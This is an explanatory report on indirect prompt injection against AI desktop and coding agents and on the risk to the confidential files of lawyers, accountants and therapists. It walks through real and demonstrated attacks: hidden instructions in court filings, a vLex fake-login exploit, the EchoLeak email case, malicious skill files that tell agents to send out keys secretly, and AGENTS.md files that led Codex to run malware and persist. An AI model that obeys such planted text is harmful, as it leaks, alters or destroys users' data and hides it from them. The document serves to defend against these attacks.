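# Prompt injection against AI desktop agents, and the risk to confidential client files

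## What a desktop agent does, and what prompt injection is

A desktop agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's own computer. It reads and changes files, runs programs and uses the web, and most products can also send messages. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow instructions that neither its user nor its operator gave. The text can be in a contract, an invoice, a web page or an email. The attacker only needs a way to get the text in front of the agent, not a password or access to the computer. This is a particular risk for lawyers, therapists, accountants and financial advisers, because an agent that works on their client files can leak, alter or delete those files on a stranger's orders, and may appear to be doing ordinary office work while it does so.

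### One task, step by step

Suppose an accountant gives an agent access to a folder and types "sort the documents in this folder and draft a summary". The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot open the folder itself, so it writes a request to open it, and a second program, the software around the model, carries out the request. The two programs continue the work in this way, in a loop.

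1. The software assembles the context, meaning all the text and images the model has before it when it decides what to do next. At the start this holds the accountant's request, the vendor's standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request to act. The first one here asks for a list of the files in the folder.
3. The software checks the call against the permissions in force, sometimes stops to ask the accountant, and then runs it. It adds the result, a list of file names, to the context.
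4. The model reads the longer context and makes its next call, perhaps to open the first document. The text of that document joins the context too. Forty documents may mean forty such rounds, and after them come calls that create subfolders, move files and save a summary.
5. The loop ends when the model writes a closing reply with no tool call in it.

Commercial desktop agents also plan their work. Claude Cowork, an office agent from the AI company Anthropic, draws up a plan and may split a large job among several sub-agents working in parallel. *Get started with Claude Cowork* gives the example of a Downloads folder with hundreds of files. Users are unlikely to read every step at that pace. *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells them not to expect to check each command, and to watch for odd patterns such as the agent opening files they never mentioned.

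By the fourth step, the context contains the accountant's words and documents written by clients, suppliers and perhaps strangers. The model reads all of this together before choosing its next action, and prompt injection exploits this.

### What an agent can reach

Anthropic sorts an agent's tools into read tools and write tools. Read tools bring material such as an inbox or a screenshot into the context. Write tools change something, for instance by deleting a file, running a command or clicking a button. The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on which of these tools it has.

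The least access a desktop agent usually gets is one folder. According to Anthropic, its agent can read and write every file in an attached folder that the user's own account can reach, and on Windows that folder may be a mapped network drive. An adviser who attaches the office's shared drive in effect gives the agent every client's files. At the other extreme, OpenAI's permissions guide (*权限* in its Chinese edition) describes a "Full access" setting that lets ChatGPT edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, without asking for approval.

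Some agents also use the computer as a person would, by taking screenshots, moving the pointer and typing. Actions taken this way skip some of the checks that apply to file operations. Anthropic warns that no sandbox (an isolated environment) separates Claude from whatever is on the screen. If Claude clicks a link in a permitted app, the link opens even if it leads to an app the user never permitted.

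ChatGPT can also work in a person's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where that person has already signed in, as OpenAI explains in *Using your computer and browser*. For an accountant, these sites could include the bank and the tax authority's portal, with the password and security code already entered.

Connectors link the agent to other services such as email, a calendar or cloud storage. With an email connector, anyone who knows the address can send text that the agent will read, and the agent may be able to send email itself. If the agent also has access to a client folder, it may be able to email confidential files to an attacker.

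### The main products in late 2026

Claude Cowork began as a program on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it became available on the web and mobile phones on 7 July 2026, with sessions running remotely. It now normally runs in the cloud. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, it still needs the desktop app to reach local files, use the user's own browser and control the screen. If the app is closed, the session continues without that access. "Desktop" therefore now describes what the agent can access more than where it runs. Running in the cloud protects the user's machine and network from the code that Claude runs but, as Anthropic itself says, does not limit what Claude reads or what it does through the access a user has granted.

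OpenAI's counterpart is ChatGPT Work, which it announced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The desktop version can use local files and apps, control the screen, and use plugins for email, cloud storage and office chat. By default, it can read and edit files in its current workspace, and it asks permission before going online or outside that workspace. TechFinitive's reviewer tried the default setting for *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* and found the permission requests irritatingly frequent, which may help explain why people loosen it. On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Work cannot open files on the computer directly. It can, however, start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, so a stranger's email may start the agent while the user is away.

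Microsoft's agent, Copilot Cowork, is nominally more restricted because it cannot open files stored on the user's device, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*. It works with the user's own permissions in email, calendars, Teams, and Microsoft's cloud storage, OneDrive and SharePoint. It can also use the Edge browser on the user's machine, including sites where the user is already signed in. The lack of local access gives little protection to a practice that keeps its client files in OneDrive. The restriction may also be temporary. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced a preview of a different feature, Copilot Actions, that worked directly on local files inside a contained workspace. In October 2026, Nová's *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* reported that Microsoft plans to give Copilot access to local files on Copilot+ PCs within months.

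No single vendor decides the settings for open-source agents. The best known is OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines and instruct through ordinary messaging apps. The owner's setup determines what it can access, which can be everything the owner's account can open.

The distinction between chatting with an AI and giving an agent a task is also becoming less clear. Anthropic is merging Cowork into Claude, so that Claude decides whether a request calls for a quick answer or a task. Microsoft's new Home screen combines Chat and Cowork. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) describes Copilot recommending a switch from one to the other, which the user accepts or declines. Professionals who believe their office "only uses the chatbot" may need to check what the chatbot can now do.

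### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. For example, a visitor to a company's customer-service bot enters text meant to override the company's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the system will read on someone else's behalf. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described the indirect kind and demonstrated it against applications that used language models, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The paper argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions. The assistants it studied could do little by today's standards, but the same weakness now exists in software that can open a folder of tax returns.

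The main threat to client files is indirect prompt injection, because the user doesn't have to do anything unusual to trigger it. In Anthropic's example, a person asks Claude to summarise their email, and one message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to transfer money. If the attack works, Claude follows the attacker's instruction. Models cannot reliably tell such instructions from the user's own. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted document could make Claude Cowork hand over a user's files.

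Anthropic names two conditions for a successful attack. The agent must be able to read material from outside the user's trust boundary, meaning the sources the user considers safe and controls, and it must be able to take actions that could harm the user. Anthropic first writes that both "must be true", then that attacks become "more difficult" without one of them. The weaker wording is safer to rely on, because an agent that cannot send or delete anything can still put a false figure into a summary by following instructions in a document, and an accountant who relies on the summary will pass on the error.

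### Risks that resemble it

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get a model to break its maker's rules, say by producing dangerous instructions. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may want an ordinary action that breaks no content rule, such as emailing a spreadsheet. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) places jailbreaking in the foundation model and prompt injection in the layer where the agent uses tools, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. That conclusion depends on where Chu draws the layers, and vendors do train models to resist injection. Still, a model's good record at refusing forbidden requests is poor evidence that it will ignore an instruction planted in an invoice.

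A hallucination is a false statement that the model produces with no attacker involved, such as a citation to a court case that never existed. It can look identical to an injected falsehood, but the cause is different, and so is the remedy. Checking citations catches both, but only an attacker has a reason to choose which figure is wrong.

Agents also make mistakes without being attacked. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that Codex, its programming agent, had deleted files from Mac computers. According to TechFinitive, the agent was trying to define a temporary directory and instead deleted the user's home folder, on machines where the owner had switched on full access. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* therefore lists unintended actions and prompt injection as separate risks. Narrow permissions reduce the damage from both, but only an attacker can deliberately target the most important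 file.

The last confusion, and the most common in professional offices, is between prompt injection and the vendor's own handling of client data. The first question about any AI product tends to be whether the vendor keeps client data or trains on it. That question matters because Anthropic uses its own cloud servers to process the local files that Cowork opens, OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally, and Microsoft subjects some Cowork interactions to human review. But prompt injection comes from a third party who has no contract with the vendor or the practice. Switching off training and signing the strictest data agreement on offer therefore does not reduce a practice's exposure to a hostile PDF.

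### Why access to the computer raises the stakes

The user of an ordinary chatbot chooses which documents to upload. If one contains planted text, the attacker can work with that document, the conversation, and whatever else the user has linked to the chatbot. The user of a desktop agent gives it access to a whole folder, which may hold files they have forgotten, such as a passport scan, an old settlement letter, or another client's bank details saved in the wrong place. The agent can open these as easily as the file it needs, though nobody chose to show them to an AI system.

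ChatGPT's optional Computer History adds more context by keeping a record of recent activity in chosen Mac apps and websites, so the model can recall earlier work. OpenAI warns that supplying so much context raises the chance of prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*.

The agent can also act on what it finds. *Agents on the Desktop*, a newsletter that urges readers to try these tools, praises them for gathering context more efficiently than a chatbot and for taking actions directly. Those two advantages closely match Anthropic's two conditions for an attack, so a vendor cannot simply remove the risk and leave the product intact. The harmful step will not always stand out, because, as Chu observes, harm from agents arises from the combination of authorised actions. An agent may be permitted to open a client's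 file and to send a message, but doing one after the other for the wrong person is a breach.

Anthropic advises users to avoid giving its agent access to sensitive local files, such as financial documents. Microsoft tells users to withhold confidential data that they would not want Copilot Cowork to use when acting for them. Yet OpenAI promotes ChatGPT Work for closing the monthly accounts, and Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes legal teams that use the agent to process stacks of agreements. An accountant or lawyer who took Anthropic's advice literally could not use the agent for most of the work that justifies buying it.

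## Why the model obeys text it was only asked to read

When an agent opens an invoice, the invoice reaches the model in the same form as the model's own instructions. Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, converted into numbers. Before each step, the software around the model combines the operator's rules, the user's request and the text of every file the agent has opened into one long sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the end of the sequence and predicts again. It produces both replies to the user and tool calls that move or send files this way.

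The software does label where each piece of text came from. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, describes how special tokens usually separate the operator's system message, the user's messages, the model's earlier output and the results of tool calls. A contract the agent opens arrives as a tool result. The vendor's software inserts these labels, so someone who writes a contract does not control them. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and they have only the influence that training has given them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens" and concluded that models cannot reliably rank instructions by source.

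A blanket rule against following instructions in documents would block many attacks, but it would also block ordinary work. An accountant may tell an agent to follow the instructions in a letter from the tax authority. An instruction that a fraudster has added to a similar letter may look no different from a genuine one. The agent has to work out who wrote each instruction and whether the accountant would want it carried out.

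### The comparison with databases

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a law firm's system has a box for searching by client name, and the program pastes whatever someone types there into an SQL command without checking it. A person who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may get the whole client list.

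Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a complete command with an empty slot, and supplies the typed text separately as the value for that slot. The database never treats the value as part of the command. If someone types SQL into the box, the database searches for a client with that text as their name.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks leads security staff to expect a similar remedy for language models. A database treats commands and data differently, so software can enforce the difference. A language model, he wrote, makes no such distinction internally because it only predicts the next token. He concluded that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated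 in the way that SQL injection can be. Researchers are trying to detect attacks, train models to put instructions above data, and mark data more clearly. In his view, all of these methods try to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one.

David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program with wide privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. An agent with access to an office's shared drive fits this description well. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises assuming that some attacks will get through and using conventional software outside the model to limit what they can do. He adds that a language model may not be suitable for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

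SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, has a clean remedy, but it still took a long time to go away. David C says it dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few websites built on SQL had dealt with it. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

AI companies do try to teach models to distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's rules outrank the user's requests and both outrank text from third parties. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. For web browsing, they had a second model plant instructions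 in search results and rewarded it whenever these misled the first. They then trained the first model to answer as it would have without the planted text.

The training helped, including against kinds of attack the researchers had left out of it. It also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) precisely states OpenAI's later version of the rule. The roles, from most to least trusted, are system, developer (whoever built the application), user and tool. The rule starts with B, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles in that order. Each role's instructions permit some set of replies, C. If B and C overlap, the overlap becomes the new B. If they do not, B stays the same and the model ignores that role's instructions.

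Read literally, the rule can allow a planted instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a contract that contains text telling the agent to email a copy to a stranger. The agent can do both, so the two instructions don't conflict, and the rule doesn't block the second unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids sending files. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem by treating unrelated instructions as conflicts, and by assuming that the model should ignore every instruction it met while browsing or using tools. That assumption is safer, but it would prevent an accountant from having the agent act on a letter from the tax authority.

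The new training used simple tasks. In each one, a trusted message set a rule, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and an attacking model wrote a less trusted message meant to make the trainee break it. The attacker could test drafts on the trainee and revise them. A short program then rewarded the trainee if it had kept the rule. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why the tasks were so simple. With complicated instructions, a model may fail because the task is hard, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly, and a second model acting as judge can make mistakes. A trainee can also score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious, so the dataset includes harmless requests that only look forbidden.

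The trained version of GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection, while the original resisted 44%. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack both models on the same types of tasks as those in the training set. The testers earned bounties for success and could revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, which they attacked an average of about 52 times per task. The tasks were short exercises in following a rule, so these figures do not transfer to an agent with a folder of client files, but they show how much a perfect score on a fixed test can overstate a model's resistance to people who keep trying.

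Training changes how likely the model is to produce each next token. It makes the right response more likely in many conflicts between instructions, including some that weren't in the training data, but it doesn't add a step that forces the model to check where an instruction came from before acting on it. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a defending model that had finished training, the attacker's success rate started low and rose as its training continued.

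### Role confusion

A model sometimes treats a document's words as the user's, even when the software labels the document correctly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) hypothesizes that models identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds and rely less on the label. If so, a planted command that sounds like a user's request gains a user's authority.

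To test this, the researchers used probes to see how a model classifies text internally before it answers. Probes are simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. To train them, the researchers took passages of ordinary web text and made five versions of each passage, each wrapped in the labels for a different role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The words were identical in every version, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels.

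The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probe identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when they removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. The passage's style alone was enough for the model to identify it as reasoning, even when the label contradicted it.

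In a larger experiment that was closer to a desktop agent's situation, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output, the label a document would carry. Across four models, the probes still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

The researchers also tested whether this internal reading predicts what an agent does. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to send out a private file. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. Before the agent wrote anything, the probes measured how much the model's internal reading of the command was like user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of the trials where the reading was least like user text and 70% of those where it was most like it.

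This is good evidence that style outweighs labels in the models tested, and it explains why adding clearer labels has not been enough. All four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Their broader claim, that today's defences work because models memorise known attacks and not because they recognise who is speaking, is harder to establish. A newer model that resists more attacks may have learned to respect the labels or may have trained on more examples, and we can't tell which from its success rate alone. The memorisation account fits a later report by Zorz (2026), *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist of the same one many times over.

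Memorisation also has a drawback for the user. Ye and colleagues point out that if a model resists attacks by treating requests to upload files as suspect, it must treat the user's own upload requests the same way. A solicitor's genuine request to send a bundle to a barrister would then be as suspect as an attacker's.

### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser with a built-in agent, but the statement covers all prompt injection, including attacks not yet invented. OpenAI compared the problem to scams, which persist even though people learn to spot particular ones, but it expected the practical risk to keep falling. Six months later, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher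 Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI.

With auto mode switched on, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, resisted every attack in a test of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Auto mode adds two safeguards to the model, one that scans incoming material for planted instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Some attacks succeeded against the model alone. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but noted that it holds only with auto mode on. Because the test measured the model and its safeguards together, on one kind of task, the result has little bearing on whether a language model can tell instructions from data.

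A score of zero in a finite test also does not rule out failures. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Here that is 3/129, or about 2.3%, but this limit applies only to similar scenarios, and real attackers will look for different ones. However, Anthropic gave its testers advantages that most real attackers lack, such as the chance to refine attacks directly against the test scenarios.

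Anthropic's wording was more modest than the headline. Its report on the model warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), on the same blog, describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August. He said it got past auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80% of the time. His finding concerns a different product and does not overturn the browser result, but it is a strong reason not to treat auto mode as a guarantee.

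The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further than OpenAI did. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he called prevention impossible in the general case, though he said blocking is getting much better in specific cases. A reader objected in the comments that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is reasonable, since David C's argument also depends on how current language models work.

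Wu and colleagues argued in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) that neither separators nor training on instructions addresses the problem in the model's architecture. Their method changes the architecture so that every token carries a signal showing which kind of text it belongs to, instead of relying on a label at the start of a passage. An attacker can change a document's words but not this signal. However, the model still has to learn in training how much weight to give the signal, whereas a database keeps a client's name separate from its commands without any training.

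## How hostile text reaches a professional's computer

Most of the files in a professional's office come from other people. They are untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the user could have written or altered. Attackers can insert text into these files in several ways, and not all of them involve hiding it. For example, an instruction could be in plain view in clause 34 of a long lease, and a solicitor who has asked an agent to summarise the lease probably won't read that clause.

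### Documents from clients, opponents and strangers

Anyone who can send a practice a document, including clients, opponents, suppliers and job applicants, can get text to its agent. The user must first give the agent the document or keep it in a folder the agent can read, but both are part of ordinary work. If the text is invisible on the page, a person will notice it only by chance.

*The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, by Lee and Wood (2026) of the law firm Jones Walker, describes two cases in which people have already hidden instructions to AI in court filings. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction asking its AI system to go easy on their filing, and fined them about US$16,000. The system had flagged the passage before the model processed it. In July, a man representing himself in Connecticut filed a motion containing a hidden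 message that asked any AI model reviewing it to agree with him. The message had no effect because the court does not run AI over its filings. Judge Walter Spader spotted it on a printout and later ordered the man to file on paper and in person.

Both messages were meant for a court's AI, but the other side's lawyers also receive court filings. If one of them had asked an agent to summarise the Connecticut motion, the summary might have been slanted. Spader warned the bar that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output".

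### The flaw in a legal research assistant

PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a more damaging use of hidden text. The target was Vincent AI, a research assistant on the legal platform vLex, which Lee and Wood say has more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments as users. They date the test to December 2025.

In the demonstration, a lawyer uploads a study of case law found online. The study contains an invisible passage, written as a witness's quotation, that includes web-page code. When the lawyer asks Vincent to list the direct quotations, Vincent includes the false one, and the lawyer's browser runs the code as though it were part of vLex's page. The code covers the chat with a copy of the vLex login screen, which sends any password the lawyer types to the attacker. Many users may not question the login screen, though a careful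 one might, because most people have seen a website log them out without warning.

Vincent did what the lawyer asked, and the harm came from a web page that ran whatever the model produced. The hidden passage contained no command to the model, so training a model to ignore instructions in documents, which OpenAI has worked on, might not have prevented the harm.

PromptArmor also got scripts to run in the user's browser. Because vLex stores chats, a script could run again each time someone opened the affected chat. An attacker could have used such a script to steal the token that keeps a user signed in and reach client data on the platform. PromptArmor did not report taking any client data, and it found no evidence that an attacker could run code on vLex's servers or reach another customer's data. vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them.

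### Web pages

Anyone can publish a web page, and strangers can use forums and comment sections to add text to a site that the user trusts. An agent may find this text while researching a question, and a user who never visits the page is unlikely to notice it.

Some sites also publish text files for AI systems, which human visitors rarely open. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes researchers who collected 8,265 of these files. They found that 120, each on a different site, pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put harmless software there that contacted their server whenever a machine ran it. A machine at a Fortune 500 company ran it within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. Coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's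 Codex, were involved in the installations. An attacker could have exploited these files by registering a name they still recommended, without the site owners having written anything hostile.

### Email and calendar invitations

If an agent can read a user's email, anyone who knows the user's address can send it hostile text, and the user may not even have to open the message. Hive Security, a security blog, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot made public in June 2025. Copilot reads the attacker's email while routinely summarizing the mailbox, and files from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams go to the attacker. The blog calls it the first "zero-click" prompt injection demonstrated in a production AI system, meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

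Google's security team also acknowledges that indirect prompt injections may work without any direct input from the user (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). ChatGPT Work's option to start a task when a message arrives makes this easier.

A calendar invitation also contains text that its sender wrote, often including a long description. Many calendar programs display an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an agent preparing tomorrow's schedule may read the description before a person has had a chance to notice the unfamiliar meeting.

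### Shared folders

Anyone who can save files to a shared folder can put text where an agent working in that folder can read it. In a small practice, this may include colleagues, an outside bookkeeper and clients who use an upload link, as well as anyone who breaks into one of their accounts. Cloud storage copies new files to the computer automatically, so the person running the agent doesn't have to do anything. That person may also be less suspicious of a file stored among the office's own.

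One person's careless download can affect the whole office. PromptArmor advises vLex customers to label document collections that may contain untrusted material, limit who can see them, and ban uploads from unverified internet sources. The upload ban would have kept out the case-law study used in PromptArmor's demonstration, but it does little about an opponent's disclosure documents, which a litigator has to read.

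### Skills and extensions

A skill is a set of written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. An extension is software that gives the agent new tools or connects it to another program. The author controls what goes into either kind of add-on, and so does anyone who takes over the author's account. The user has to install the add-on once, but later updates may arrive without the user having to approve them. Few people read the skills they install, although many skills are plain text that anyone can read.

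Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, report that VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, has received steadily more skill files with risky or malicious instructions since the start of 2026. They caution that not all of the files were necessarily harmful. One file directed the agent to send access keys and settings files to an outside address as "maintenance", and advised it not to tell the user. Conventional scanners look for harmful code, but this file contained only plain-language instructions, and no antivirus product flagged it for nearly two months.

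A legitimate extension can also give an attacker a way in. *PromptJacking* (Underhill, November 2025) describes flaws that the security firm Koi found in three official Claude Desktop extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. The extensions passed text into system commands without checking it, which is essentially the mistake behind SQL injection. If a user asked an everyday question and Claude consulted an attacker's page for the answer, the page could run the attacker's code on the user's computer. Anthropic rated the flaws as high severity and fixed them.

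### Instruction files and the Downloads folder case

Coding agents automatically read certain files when they start work in a folder, commonly AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain how a project works, and the agent treats the contents as legitimate instructions. An attacker who can save such a file in the right folder therefore has an advantage over one who puts hostile text in an invoice. The user only has to start the agent in that folder. The file is visible there, but a person who doesn't know what it does has little reason to open it.

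On 22 October 2026 the security firm Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, published *Markdown Is the New Executable*, which describes how the firm stopped a real customer's coding agent from installing a software package already known to be malicious. Its researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

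*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) describes a plain text file disguised as engineering guidelines. The instruction to install a package came near the end, where anyone who opened the file could have read it. The paper reports that the file's length and dull tone helped it succeed, whereas a short request to install a package was refused.

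Forever saw only one file in the wild, on one customer's machine, and an attempted installation, which it blocked before any code ran. Nobody knew how the file had got there. In its summary for executives, the firm warns that a website can drop such a file on a computer, then adds that "we caught it on a real customer's machine". A quick reader could conclude that a website had attacked the customer, but Forever did not establish that.

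It is also unclear how much harm the package would have done. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) notes that the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows computers, but he describes the planted file as relying on a macOS program.

Forever showed in a test that a website could have delivered the file. Weizman and Samet built a page that saved an AGENTS.md file to the visitor's Downloads folder without a click. The news site BleepingComputer tried it and, according to David, found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notification. Brave asked for approval first. An attentive person might notice the notification, but probably wouldn't if an agent were doing the browsing.

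The researchers then tested two coding agents. When they gave OpenAI's Codex the attacker's own file, it ran the malware or a harmless substitute in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used the substitute, which opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex also changed its own settings so that every later session on the computer would run the attacker's command, whatever folder the user had opened. According to Markovic, Codex follows the file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

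In a different file, the researchers asked Claude Code to change a setting so that its messages went to their server instead of to Anthropic, along with the user's login token. Claude made the change about half the time. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that the researchers also got code to run within the same session in about a fifth of attempts. Weizman and Samet found Claude much harder to fool than Codex, but the two percentages come from different attacks and do not measure the gap between the products.

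Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, according to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. The researchers, Weizman and Samet, argued that the companies had nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. But the companies still bear some responsibility, because an agent could ask for approval before following an instruction file from the internet, as operating systems already do before running a downloaded program.

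Forever found that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, so this does not mean that half of all users are exposed in this way. KIberblick notes that nobody has independently checked Forever's numbers.

The tests covered coding agents, not office products such as Claude Cowork. However, Anthropic suggests sorting a Downloads folder as one use for Cowork. An office agent doing that job could open AGENTS.md and read a stranger's instructions, even if it treated the file like any other document.

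### Criminal use in 2026

By the summer of 2026, criminals were selling tools for indirect prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the security company Proofpoint had watched sellers develop, refine and advertise them on closed forums. Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month and lists PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations as the carriers, all of which a professional office receives daily. Proofpoint describes the methods as "still experimental" but not hypothetical. An advertisement is evidence that a seller expects buyers, but it doesn't establish that the tool works or that anyone has used it successfully.

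Hostile text has also appeared on public websites. Zscaler, another security company, found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Proofpoint cites a scam page that Unit 42 discovered, with hidden text meant to make AI systems that review advertisements approve the page.

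Google has made the broadest survey. It used an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The researchers searched for known patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, SecurityWeek reports. These were a serious problem because many of the detected passages came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

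Most of the genuine cases were pranks, attempts to influence search rankings or basic experiments, according to daily.dev's summary of Google's study. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and a small number of the injections tried to make an AI system send out data. But Google did not see significant amounts of advanced attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes its conclusion that attackers had not yet used researchers' published methods at scale. This is the best evidence that advanced attacks were still fairly rare on the open web in early 2026. It is of little use for judging the risk to a law firm's inbox, because the survey did not cover emails or private documents, and a search for known patterns can miss new ones.

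Most evidence of actual losses involves software developers. FixVibeCode's *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* recounts a case that the security firm Field Effect detected in April. A developer copied a software project whose configuration led an agent to download and run a program that stole passwords and other credentials within two minutes of the first download. Falcon Internet describes a wider campaign called Miasma, which it says Microsoft and several security firms are tracking.

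Some incidents labeled as prompt injection involve little or no prompt injection. Xcitium's *OpenClaw’s Top Skill* reports more than 7,000 downloads of fake skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Installing one of these is much like installing a malicious app, and the download count doesn't show how many people lost data. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra linked another file to a known group of attackers, but that file could start a download when someone opened the project folder in a code editor, whether or not an AI model had read it.

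None of these reports documents the theft of client files from a lawyer, therapist, accountant or financial adviser through prompt injection. EchoLeak and the attacks on Vincent AI and Claude Cowork were researchers' demonstrations. The hidden messages in the court filings were real attempts that failed, and Forever blocked the installation on its customer's machine. The lack of a public case is only modestly reassuring, because a hijacked agent uses access the user has already given it, so a stolen file may leave no trace that a small practice would recognise. Developers may also have been targeted first because they adopted agents early and keep valuable access keys on their machines, not because their agents are easier to deceive.

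## How a hijacked agent leaks, alters or destroys files

Once an agent starts following planted text, the damage depends on what the agent can do. To steal a file, an attacker has to make the agent open it and then get the contents off the computer. Altering or deleting a file doesn't require that second step, so a practice that blocks theft can still end up with a wrong figure in a tax return or a gap in a client's records.

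### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data, such as a folder of client files
- exposure to untrusted content, such as a contract drafted by the other side
- a way to communicate outward, such as sending an email or requesting a web page

An email account may supply all three by itself, since it holds private letters, receives messages from strangers and can send replies.

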